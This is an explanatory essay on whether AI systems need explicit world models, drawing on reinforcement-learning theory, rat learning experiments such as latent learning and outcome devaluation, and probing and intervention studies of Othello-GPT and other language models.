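# Habit or World Model: Whether AI Systems Need an Explicit Model of Their Environment to Understand It

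## Habits, internal models and the meanings of "explicit"

A system can act well in its surroundings because it has learned which response suits each situation, or because it has a model of those surroundings and uses it to work out what to do. Suppose two people drive the same route to the same office every morning. One has memorised the turns, and the other knows the street map. Someone who followed them for a year would see no difference. But if the city closes a bridge on the route, the driver who knows the map can take a tunnel and arrive a little late, while the driver who memorised the turns won't know how to continue.

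Psychologists call the memorised kind of behaviour a habit: a learned link from situation to response that operates without reference to the expected outcome. A world model is internal structure that represents the states of an environment and, in a stronger sense of the term, how actions change those states. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. By a model he meant any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations as the tide does.

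AI researchers now disagree about whether the neural networks they train rely on habits or world models, and whether a network without a world model could understand anything. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among those who think world models are essential, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s. Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because people use "model", and especially "explicit", to mean different things.

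### Model-free and model-based learning

The distinction between habit and knowledge of the environment goes back to Edward Tolman's work with rats in mazes. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace it from there to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. They describe an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit persists because past reward reinforced it, whether or not the agent still wants the outcome.

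Reinforcement learning has a standard notation for this, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s' and delivers a reward r. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the rule that maps its situation to an action; if the agent can pursue different goals, the rule also takes the goal as an input. The transition function, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to s'. This function describes the environment rather than the agent, so an agent may have an excellent policy without containing a copy of the transition function.

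A model-free learner estimates the value of each action directly from reward. It keeps a stored value Q(s, a) and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + V(s') − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size and V(s') is the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from the new state (the formula leaves out the usual discount on later rewards). The bracket is a prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. A model-based learner instead learns the transition function and computes values from it when it needs them:

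Q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ r + V(s') ]

The sum runs over every state s' that might follow. The learner finds V(s') by repeating the calculation from s', so the whole computation forms a tree of possible futures.

Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes and the tunnel 35, with each minute counted as a reward of −1. A model-free driver who treats each route as a single action has stored −20 for the bridge and −35 for the tunnel. After the closure, the bridge route takes 60 minutes, including the barrier and detour. With a step size of one quarter, the first wasted morning moves the bridge's stored value from −20 to −30, which still beats the tunnel. The second moves it to −37.5, and the driver switches to the tunnel. A model-based driver who hears of the closure on the radio sets the probability of crossing by the bridge to zero, recomputes, and takes the tunnel that same morning. Model-based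 planning is more flexible, but the tree of possible actions and outcomes soon grows too large to search. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as trading computation for memory, since it needs little computation to run but uses experience inefficiently.

Textbook accounts pair habit with model-free learning, but the two match only loosely. The memorised turns at the start of this section's example are a chain of actions carried out as a unit, and the driver need not have stored a value for any of them. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) discusses an account on which habits are learned action sequences and a goal-directed process chooses among single actions and whole sequences. Someone can therefore plan a day carefully and still drive to work by rote. The term "model-free" also describes only how an agent learned, not what the learning produced. *What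 Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points to navigation agents in which Erik Wijmans and colleagues found map-like internal representations, although nobody had given the agents a model or a module for learning one.

### Where things stand and how they change

A driver could know where the car is without knowing which streets lead where, or the reverse. The technical literature makes the same distinction. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates the state, an internal representation of the current environment, from the dynamics, a function that takes the present state and an action and returns the next state.

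People in this debate often shift between claims about state and claims about dynamics. A researcher who can read a board position from a network's activations has evidence about state. A critic who replies that the network cannot simulate the consequences of a move is talking about dynamics, and both may be right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds a related split in the literature between researchers who value a world model for interpreting the present situation and those who value it for predicting what comes next. A model of the first kind may capture the state well but generate poor images of the future, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose track of hidden objects or of what an action would do.

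### Five properties that people call "explicit" or confuse with it

Specialists use "explicit" in incompatible ways, even in the same year. Oh calls a world model explicit if it learns the environment's dynamics in a form that an agent can run forward step by step, and implicit if its representations contain predictive structure but it has no separate dynamics function. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for hand-programmed simulators and classes learned neural models as implicit. A neural network trained to predict a robot's next state is therefore explicit in Oh's terms and implicit in the DEVS paper's. Naming the property at issue is safer than relying on the word "explicit". The first three items below are meanings of "explicit", and the last two are separate claims that people often confuse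 with them.

| Property | What it amounts to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model | Designers built and trained a distinct component to predict the environment | A robot has one network that predicts the next camera image and another that chooses movements |
| Decodable | A simple method reads the environment's state from the network's activations | A weighted sum of activations gives the contents of a square on a game board |
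| Reportable | The system can state the model or its content in words | A driver tells a passenger which streets cross the river |
| Causally used | A change to the internal representation changes behaviour as if the environment had changed | Researchers edit the activations to remove a piece, and the network's next move suits the edited board |
| Encoded in the policy | An observer can infer the environment's workings from the system's choices | Someone who watches a driver choose routes to many addresses reconstructs the street plan |

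In practice, a model can be explicit in one of these senses but not in another. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, so a model can guide behavior without being reportable. A separate model need not be decodable. Li and colleagues remark that the prediction networks David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber named "world models" in 2018 do not necessarily contain a world model in the sense of a readable internal state.

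Explicitness also comes in degrees. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit to the degree that a system can use it without much further computation. The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most readers must calculate before they can use the phrase, unless they know the powers of five by heart. Similarly, a driver might memorise the turns for forty different trips. Together, those lists show how a large part of the city connects, but working out one detour from them would take an evening with pencil and paper. By Kirsh's measure, the lists contain the street plan but hardly make it explicit.

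### Training, probes and interventions

Kirsh's measure concerns how much work the system itself must do to extract the information. This is hard to observe in a neural network, so researchers instead measure how much work an outsider must do to extract it.

Many of the networks in dispute learned by predicting the next item in a sequence, such as a word, a move in a game or a turn at a junction. The network receives the sequence so far as lists of numbers. Each layer transforms them in turn, and the intermediate results are called activations. The last layer assigns a probability to every possible next item. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct item. This logarithmic penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the network's weights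 slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next example. The procedure contains no description of a board or a city, but the network may come to represent one because that helps it predict. It may also learn many narrow rules whose combined output is usually right, with no single compact procedure behind them. Researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

To find out which, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. For a network trained on chess moves, a researcher might record the activations at several thousand points in different games, note whether a white piece stands on a certain square each time, then fit the probe to part of this data and test it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations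 through one or two layers of its own, so it can detect combinations such as "one of these two numbers is high, but not both", which no single weighted sum can express.

That extra power is a drawback. If the activations held only a copy of the move list, a big enough probe could learn to play through the moves and report every position correctly, even though the network hadn't computed those positions. Li and colleagues argue that success with a very complex probe shows that the input contained the information and that the network did not destroy it, which is mostly a fact about the input. Linear probes are less likely to mislead, but they still can, because some weighted sum of thousands of activations will track some simple fact by luck. As a control, Li and colleagues adapt an idea from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They suggest replacing the network's processing with a random transformation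 of the same input and checking whether an equally simple probe can still learn the fact.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found, because the output may depend on other parts of the activations. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they edit the activations and observe the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron affected the tone but did not determine which character came next, and a later paper questioned its role in prediction. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar edit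 to a language model's representation of where objects are, with evidence that the model's predictions depend on that representation.

### A definition with the trivial cases removed

Li and colleagues build these tools into a definition. A network has a world model, in their sense, if its computation passes through a representation of the process that generated its data, and if that representation does not follow trivially from the data or the task. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room, and the camera, a function α, turns it into input X. The network computes its output Y in two stages, f₁ from the input to internal activations Z and f₂ from the activations to the motors. The candidate model M is the robot's place on a floor plan. M qualifies only if two ways of arriving at it agree:

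φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

On the left, φ₁ maps the room directly to the floor plan, as a person with a tape measure might. On the right, the camera takes a picture, the first half of the network processes it, and a probe g reads the result. Both φ₁ and g have to be simple, for the same reasons that probes generally do. The model also counts as causal only if some aspect of the output, such as the direction of travel, can be predicted from M alone.

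For Li and colleagues, whether a program has a model of a game does not depend on its behaviour. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, even if its answers are perfect.

The clause about the task is easy to apply. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" when no equally simple function could read it from the output. If engineers train a network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, it is no surprise that the network represents favourability. The clause about the data is harder to apply. They call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input, but an input can contain more information than it appears to. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough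 to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions. A network that is given one fluctuating number and represents the whole system may therefore be doing little more than storing the last few readings.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama-2, a language model from Meta, and recovered the rough coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. They called these "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers summarising the words it tends to appear near. A place name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and no neural network processes the name. Probes on these vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent of the variation in year of death, compared with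 about 87 and 78 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between towns of the same name, reached 79 and 80 percent on the items they covered, level with Llama-2 on year of death.

Llama-2 is still substantially more accurate on places, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres against 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors, even though the names were already disambiguated for the vectors. But a predictor given only the country captures 96 percent of the variation, and even Llama-2 ordered places within countries poorly (a correlation of 0.35 for latitude). When Barenholtz kept a whole continent out of the probe's training, probes on every representation did worse than guessing that continent's average position. A map should help with both tasks. The comparison is not quite Li and colleagues' test, since word vectors distil a large body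 of text and the input to Llama-2 was a bare name. It does address the same concern, and it leaves linear decoding of geography as weak evidence for a map. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and the word-vector results have no bearing on interventions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires little. It allows approximate matches, so a network can satisfy it and still rely on heuristics for much of what it does. It also allows local models that hold only for some inputs, which they suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. And it covers only state, so a network could meet every condition, including causal use, and still be unable to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

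## Rats: how experiments separate habit from knowledge of the environment

Rats can't report what they know, and the psychologists who first argued about maze learning could not record rats' brain activity as they ran. They had only behaviour to study, and two animals can behave alike for different reasons. Experiments in this tradition therefore let the animal learn something, then change one fact about the situation without giving it a chance to see its old response fail. The experimenter then watches whether the animal's behaviour changes, which it should not do if it is a habit.

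### Learning a maze without food

For much of the early twentieth century, most learning theorists thought habits were enough. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* traces to experiments with cats solving puzzles, holds that reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal made in it. The animal does not have to learn that the response brings food. Clark Hull turned this stimulus-response theory into algebra. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, gives his original formula:

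reaction potential = D × H

Reaction potential is the tendency to make a response, D is a drive such as hunger, and H is habit strength, which depends mainly on how often reward has followed the response.

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-junctions and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data, errors fell steadily among the rats that always got food and slightly over 17 days among those that never did. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after the rats had found food only once. Ormrod (2008) points out that this group went on to do better than the rats that had found food from the start. Psychologists call this effect latent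 learning, and AI researchers have since looked for it in language models.

Hull's original formula cannot produce that drop. By day 11 the third group had made almost no rewarded responses, so its habits should have been weak, and one meal should have strengthened them only a little. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman concluded that the rats had been building a map of the maze all along and used it once they had a reason to. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the usual modern reading of that article as a break with behaviourism projects later psychology onto it, so Tolman's "map" may have meant something less than an inner picture that the rat consulted.

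The stimulus-response theorists had a reply. Hull later added a term for incentive, K, the value the animal places on the outcome. His student Kenneth Spence went further and held that reward doesn't build habits at all. Habits grow when a response repeatedly occurs in a situation, and reward only changes the incentive:

reaction potential = H × (D + K) − I

Here I stands for inhibition. Suppose ten days of wandering have left a rat with a habit strength of 0.6 for the correct turn at some junction and 0.5 for the blind alley. With D at 1, K at 0 and no inhibition, the correct turn leads by 0.1. If one meal raises K to 4, the lead becomes 0.5, and the rat, which barely favored the correct turn before, now takes it most of the time without having learned anything new about the maze. The initial difference is easy to explain. One-way doors stopped the rats from retracing their steps and each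 completed run ended at the food box, so the last turn a rat made at every junction was the correct one.

Applied this way, the reply explains more than its reputation suggests, including both the sudden drop in errors and the slight improvement in rats that never found food. But accepting it means giving up the law of effect, because it implies that animals learn without reward. What they learn remains in dispute, and a list of favoured turns would fit Tolman and Honzik's data about as well as a map.

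A blocked path should tell the two apart. In 1946 Tolman and colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food along a runway with several right-angled bends, then closed it and offered a fan of new paths. Many rats took one that pointed roughly at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of the attempts to repeat this, reports poor replicability and little evidence that rats take shortcuts. The original also had a flaw: the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat that simply headed for the lamp would have looked like a rat with a map. (Researchers have since set a similar detour problem for a network trained on taxi rides.)

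Brain recordings provide better evidence. Rats often hesitate at a junction and look back and forth, and those that do so more are better learners. Dolan and Dayan describe the activity at these moments in the hippocampus, where "place cells" fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The activity sweeps ahead of the rat's position to places further down one of the paths, and these sweeps correlate with the path it then takes. This is evidence of a decodable model that includes places the rat might go as well as where it is. The evidence that rats use the model is cruder, because it comes from damaging the hippocampus, which stops the looking back and forth but also removes much more than this one representation.

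### Making the food unpleasant

It is hard to separate habit from knowledge of the environment in a maze, because a rat may approach cues it associates with food, whatever it knows about the results of its actions. Later experimenters switched to levers and asked the narrower question of whether a rat presses because it expects a particular food and wants it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson answered this question in 1981 with a procedure called outcome devaluation.

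1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also receive a second kind free, whatever they do.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes one kind of pellet unpleasant by following it with an injection that causes nausea. The rat comes to refuse that pellet.
3. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces any food.

The second step keeps the lever apart from the illness. The rat has never pressed and then felt sick, so a learner that stores only the value of pressing has had no reason to revise it. The third step withholds the pellets, because otherwise the rat could press, taste one and give up, which any habit learner would also do eventually. The rats that had turned against the free pellets serve as a control for the effects of illness, since they had been just as ill.

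Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellet they worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had developed an aversion to the pellet they got for free. They must have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. Dolan and Dayan describe a companion test that leaves the food unchanged but makes it equally available whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less.

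Early devaluation experiments gave conflicting results. In 1933 Tolman trained rats to run to a food box, then put them directly into the box and gave them an electric shock. Back at the start, they ran straight to the box again. Neal Miller got the opposite result two years later and explained it without assuming that the rats expected a shock. He used Hull's idea of a fractional anticipatory goal response, which UTEP's *Clark Hull* illustrates with a rat in a maze. After enough runs, the rat starts to salivate and chew before it reaches the food. These small movements produce sensations that can trigger further responses. In Miller's account, a shock in the food box links those sensations to flinching or freezing. When the rat returns to the start, the alley sets off a little chewing, the chewing sets off a little freezing, and the rat slows down.

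Some later results are hard to fit into such a chain. Kerfoot and colleagues (2007) played a tone to rats while sugar solution flowed into their mouths, and later made the rats ill after sugar alone. When the tone sounded again with plain water, the rats gaped, as rats do at a disgusting taste. They had never gaped at the tone or the sugar before, so the tone was not bringing back an old response. It seems to have reminded them of the sugar, which they now found disgusting. Dolan and Dayan report a related finding with a lever. Some thirsty rats learned to press it for water and others for a salt solution. When experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the salt-trained rats pressed more, even though both groups had learned to press when thirsty and the lever now delivered nothing. A stimulus-response theorist can still suppose that the lever evokes some tiny salt-specific movement,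 which salt hunger amplifies. But that movement would then serve the same function as an expectation, leaving little difference between the theories beyond terminology.

These experiments infer what the rat knows from its behaviour, without reading its neural activity or asking it for a report. Devaluation comes closest to what the previous section's table calls causal use, because the experimenter changes one piece of the rat's knowledge and the relevant behaviour changes accordingly. The model it reveals may be tiny, though, because a rat could know that a lever gives a particular pellet, which is a fact about dynamics, without knowing anything else about its surroundings.

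Longer training can remove the effect. Rats that have pressed one lever for one food over many sessions keep pressing after the food has become worthless to them, especially if its delivery depends partly on elapsed time, so that faster pressing earns little extra. The standard interpretation is that a deliberate action has turned into a habit, and lesion studies support this. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes them insensitive early in training. Two processes seem to develop side by side and compete for control. An overtrained rat may therefore still know what the lever delivers but not act on that knowledge.

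The effect of training has been much harder to establish in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that after brief training, participants responded less for a food they no longer wanted, but after extensive training they did not. However, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which more practice failed to produce habits of this kind. People do have habits, but a few days of pressing buttons may be too little to create one that a laboratory test can detect. The method is also weak because researchers infer a habit when behaviour fails to change, which can happen for other reasons, such as inattention or a poor memory of which button went with which food.

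### A reward after an unlikely turn

Devaluation can also test each animal only once per food, since a food can become disgusting for the first time only once. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) devised a task for people that provides evidence on every trial. The person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to stage X 70 percent of the time and to stage Y the other 30 percent, while B does the reverse. At the second stage the person chooses again, between options whose chances of paying out change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

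Suppose every option currently has an estimated value of 0.5, and a learner moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. The person chooses A, lands in Y against the odds, picks an option there and wins a reward of 1. A simple model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward. The value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so it chooses A again. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning option in Y to 0.6 and then asks how best to get back there:

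value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It switches to B, which it has not just tried and which has not just paid. The two learners disagree only after a rare transition:

| First choice led to | Outcome | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual stage | Reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Its usual stage | No reward | Switch | Switch |
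| The rare stage | Reward | Repeat | Switch |
| The rare stage | No reward | Switch | Repeat |

According to Dolan and Dayan, a hybrid of model-free and model-based calculation described people's choices best, and individuals varied widely in how much they relied on each. Participants relied mainly on model-free choice when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time. Those who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that boosts dopamine, became more model-based.

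Jan Gläscher and colleagues used a similar task to test latent learning in people. They first taught participants which choices led where, without rewards, and then told them what each end point was worth. Participants chose sensibly straight away, which a model-free learner could not have done because it had no rewards to learn from. Yet the model's influence soon faded, although nothing had contradicted it. Dolan and Dayan mention the suggestion that this is a fast version of habit formation. They also discuss the possibility that the model-based system trains the model-free one. In Daw's task, activity in the ventral striatum, a region normally associated with model-free learning, also tracked prediction errors computed from the model. If the model-based system does train the model-free one, behaviour that looks model-free may partly reflect earlier planning.

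A hybrid formula that fits people's choices also doesn't prove that the brain runs exactly those two calculations. It might run a third.

### Remembering which states tend to follow

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed one, the successor representation. Instead of action values or individual transitions, a learner of this kind stores how often it expects to visit every other state from the one it is in:

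M(s, s') = expected value of Σ γᵗ · 1[sₜ = s'], starting from s₀ = s

The term 1[sₜ = s'] equals 1 if the learner is in state s' after t steps and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount that makes distant visits count for less. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward available there gives the value of the present state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s') R(s')

A driver with this kind of knowledge would know that taking the bridge road usually leads him past a certain bakery. If the bakery starts giving away bread, he can tell at once that the bridge road has become more attractive. But he has stored where he tends to end up, not how the individual streets connect, so when the bridge closes he still expects that road to lead him past the bakery.

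Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used this weakness to design an experiment on people. Participants learned two chains of stages, from 1 to 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4 to 6, with different rewards at the end. If stage 5 gives a reward of 10 and stage 6 a reward of 1, for example, stage 1 is the better place to start. Participants then relearned part of the task from stages 3 and 4, without returning to stages 1 and 2. In one condition, the rewards were swapped, so in this example stage 5 would now give 1 and stage 6 would give 10. In the other, the rewards stayed the same, but stage 3 now led to 6 and stage 4 to 5. Finally, the experimenters asked participants which starting stage they preferred. In both conditions, the right answer would now be stage 2.

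A model-free learner gets both conditions wrong because it has not returned to stage 1 since the change. A model-based learner gets both right. A learner with a successor representation succeeds when the rewards swap, because it correctly predicts that stage 1 leads to stage 5 and has learned that stage 5 now gives a reward of 1. When the routes cross, it updates what follows stages 3 and 4, but it still predicts that stage 1 leads to stage 5 and the reward of 10. Participants adjusted in both conditions but did better with changed rewards than with changed routes. A mixture of a successor representation and some model-based planning predicts this pattern, but none of the three learners does so alone.

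A rat relying on a successor representation could pass a devaluation test, because devaluation changes the value of an outcome but not the route to it. It could also pass Tolman and Honzik's maze experiment, where introducing food on day 11 changed the reward at one place but not the layout. Calling a successor representation a world model stretches the term. It contains real predictions about the environment, but they mix how the environment works with how the animal usually behaves, and recovering the layout would require separating the two.

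That mixing affects behaviour. Karn and Munn let some rats explore an unrewarded maze until they reached the place where food would later appear, and removed others from wherever they happened to be after a similar time. Both groups later learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze, but the rats whose walks had ended at the future food site learned fastest. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) simulated this in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, using a neural-network version of the successor representation. Their agent spent 50 trials in the maze without reward, then 50 with a reward at the goal. It showed latent learning, and it learned faster after walks that had ended at the goal. A comparison agent that learned from replayed experience without a successor representation did not show this difference. Agents failed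 to master the task unless the simulation repeatedly replayed the goal state leading to itself, a step meant to imitate the time real rats spend confined in the goal box.

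## Othello and chess networks trained on lists of moves

Neural networks are easier to examine than rats because a researcher can record and change any activation. Board games suit this work because the rules determine the exact state of the board, so a researcher can check a board decoded from a network against the true one. None of the networks in this section has a separate model of the game. Researchers tested whether a board can be decoded from the networks' activations and whether it causally affects their output.

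In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

A list of Othello moves records only where the players placed their discs. A disc that Black placed on move 5 may be white by move 12 and black again by move 20, so a reader has to work through the captures to find each disc's colour.

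### A board that nobody showed the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on about 20 million random legal games. (Three of them, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model discussed in the first section.) The network has eight layers, each with 512 activations for every move in the list. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, and it began with no information that C4 is next to B4. Its only task was to predict the next move. Because the moves were chosen at random and not to win, any legal move could come next, so the best prediction was to divide the probability among all of them.

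On games outside the training set, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the remaining games predicted an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time on sequences it could not have seen. A third network, trained on about 140,000 games from human championships, predicted illegal moves 5 percent of the time. It had far fewer games to learn from, and good players avoid many legal moves.

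The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 percent at every layer, not much better than the rate of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent in the seventh layer, compared with 26 percent on the untrained network. The untrained network served as a control because it passes on a scrambled version of the same moves, and the probes could not reconstruct the board from it.

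To test whether the network used the board state detected by the probe to predict moves, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified it as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move that was missing. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it, so the edited network was predicting moves for the altered board rather than the one its input described.

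A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The edits reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained these positions, so the network cannot have memorized the legal moves for each whole board. It might still have learned rules about single lines of discs, since each line on an impossible board can also appear in ordinary games.

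An edit at a single layer didn't last. In an example from Li and colleagues, the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer after the edit, because later layers still draw on unedited information from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer up to the last, and got the best results when they started at the fourth. They also used these edits to measure how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

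### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board from the same network when trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to about 99.5 percent in the later layers, slightly better than the nonlinear probes. The earlier failure of linear probes had suggested that the network stored its board in a more complicated form.

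A little algebra shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then, with 1 for black and −1 for white,

colour = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe cannot compute it. If the network stores m, a linear probe trained to predict colours can tell occupied squares from empty ones but not black from white. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why Li and colleagues succeeded with one.

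The relative labels also suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. A network that used black and white would need to learn every capture twice, once for each player. Nanda and colleagues warn users of probes that the categories that seem natural to a person may not be the ones the network uses. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

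The finding also made edits much simpler. Each label corresponds to a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the researchers could add to the activations at every layer. Adding the "mine" direction for a square turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the average number of errors fell from about 2.7 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. By this point, the board in Othello-GPT was explicit in two of the senses set out earlier, because a very simple method could decode it and the network causally used it.

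### How the network computes the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the present position from the whole list of moves more or less at once. It cannot replay the game and update the board after each move, as a person would, because information passes through only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found some of the components involved. Some gather information from the player's own moves and others from the opponent's, so each attends to every second move in the list. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When the researchers removed that signal for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Measured against those moves, the predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. Of all the Othello results, this comes closest to a representation of dynamics,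 though it concerns the effect of a move that has already happened.

In 2024 four researchers, including Adam Karvonen, traced the computation down to single neurons and posted an interim report called *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found many independent rules, each of which applies to a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, implements this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

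The player who just moved to A4 is now the opponent. D4 is one of the four centre squares, so it always holds a disc, and a capture from A4 to D4 would leave all the discs in between the same colour. But the rule does not check colours. If C4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move captured only B4, and D4 may still belong to the other side. The rule also applies only to these squares, while a general rule about captures would apply to the same arrangement anywhere on the board. The network gets the board right nearly every time because many such rules add to or subtract from the evidence for each square during the computation.

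The researchers could not rule out that a compact algorithm operates alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there is none. A commenter under the post thought the network might be close to the best that its architecture allows. This is plausible, because a program with a loop can apply one capture rule repeatedly to different squares, whereas a network with eight layers and no loop needs its rules laid out side by side. Local rules in such a network may reflect the limits of its architecture as much as any failure to learn.

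Whether the network represents the board and how it arrives at that representation are different questions. A display of the weather is just as much a map if a thousand rules of thumb produced it as if a few equations did. The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later gave asks for a simple route from the activations to the board, and Othello-GPT has one. It does not ask for a simple route from the moves to the activations. By their standard, then, the network has a world model and computes it with a bag of heuristics. (Researchers have described a similar bag of heuristics in language models that do arithmetic, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a more sceptical conclusion from the Othello case.)

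How a network computes the board still affects its behaviour. A single procedure for captures would work in any position, including very strange ones, while a collection of local rules works where training supplied enough examples to fix its mistakes and may fail in positions that rarely come up in ordinary test games.

The step from board to move seems to involve shortcuts too. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board could first be decoded with the layer where the list of legal moves was first correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a rule such as "this square is empty and has opposing discs around it" may be enough. The network still used the board in the second half of the game,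 since edits to it changed the predictions almost as reliably as before, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits. The network probably uses several methods at once, only some of which depend on the board.

### Seven language models on the same task

Othello-GPT is a single small network, so its results might not hold for other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the task with seven language models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, each model produced an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help when the models had the full set, and it often made the results worse when they had less data.

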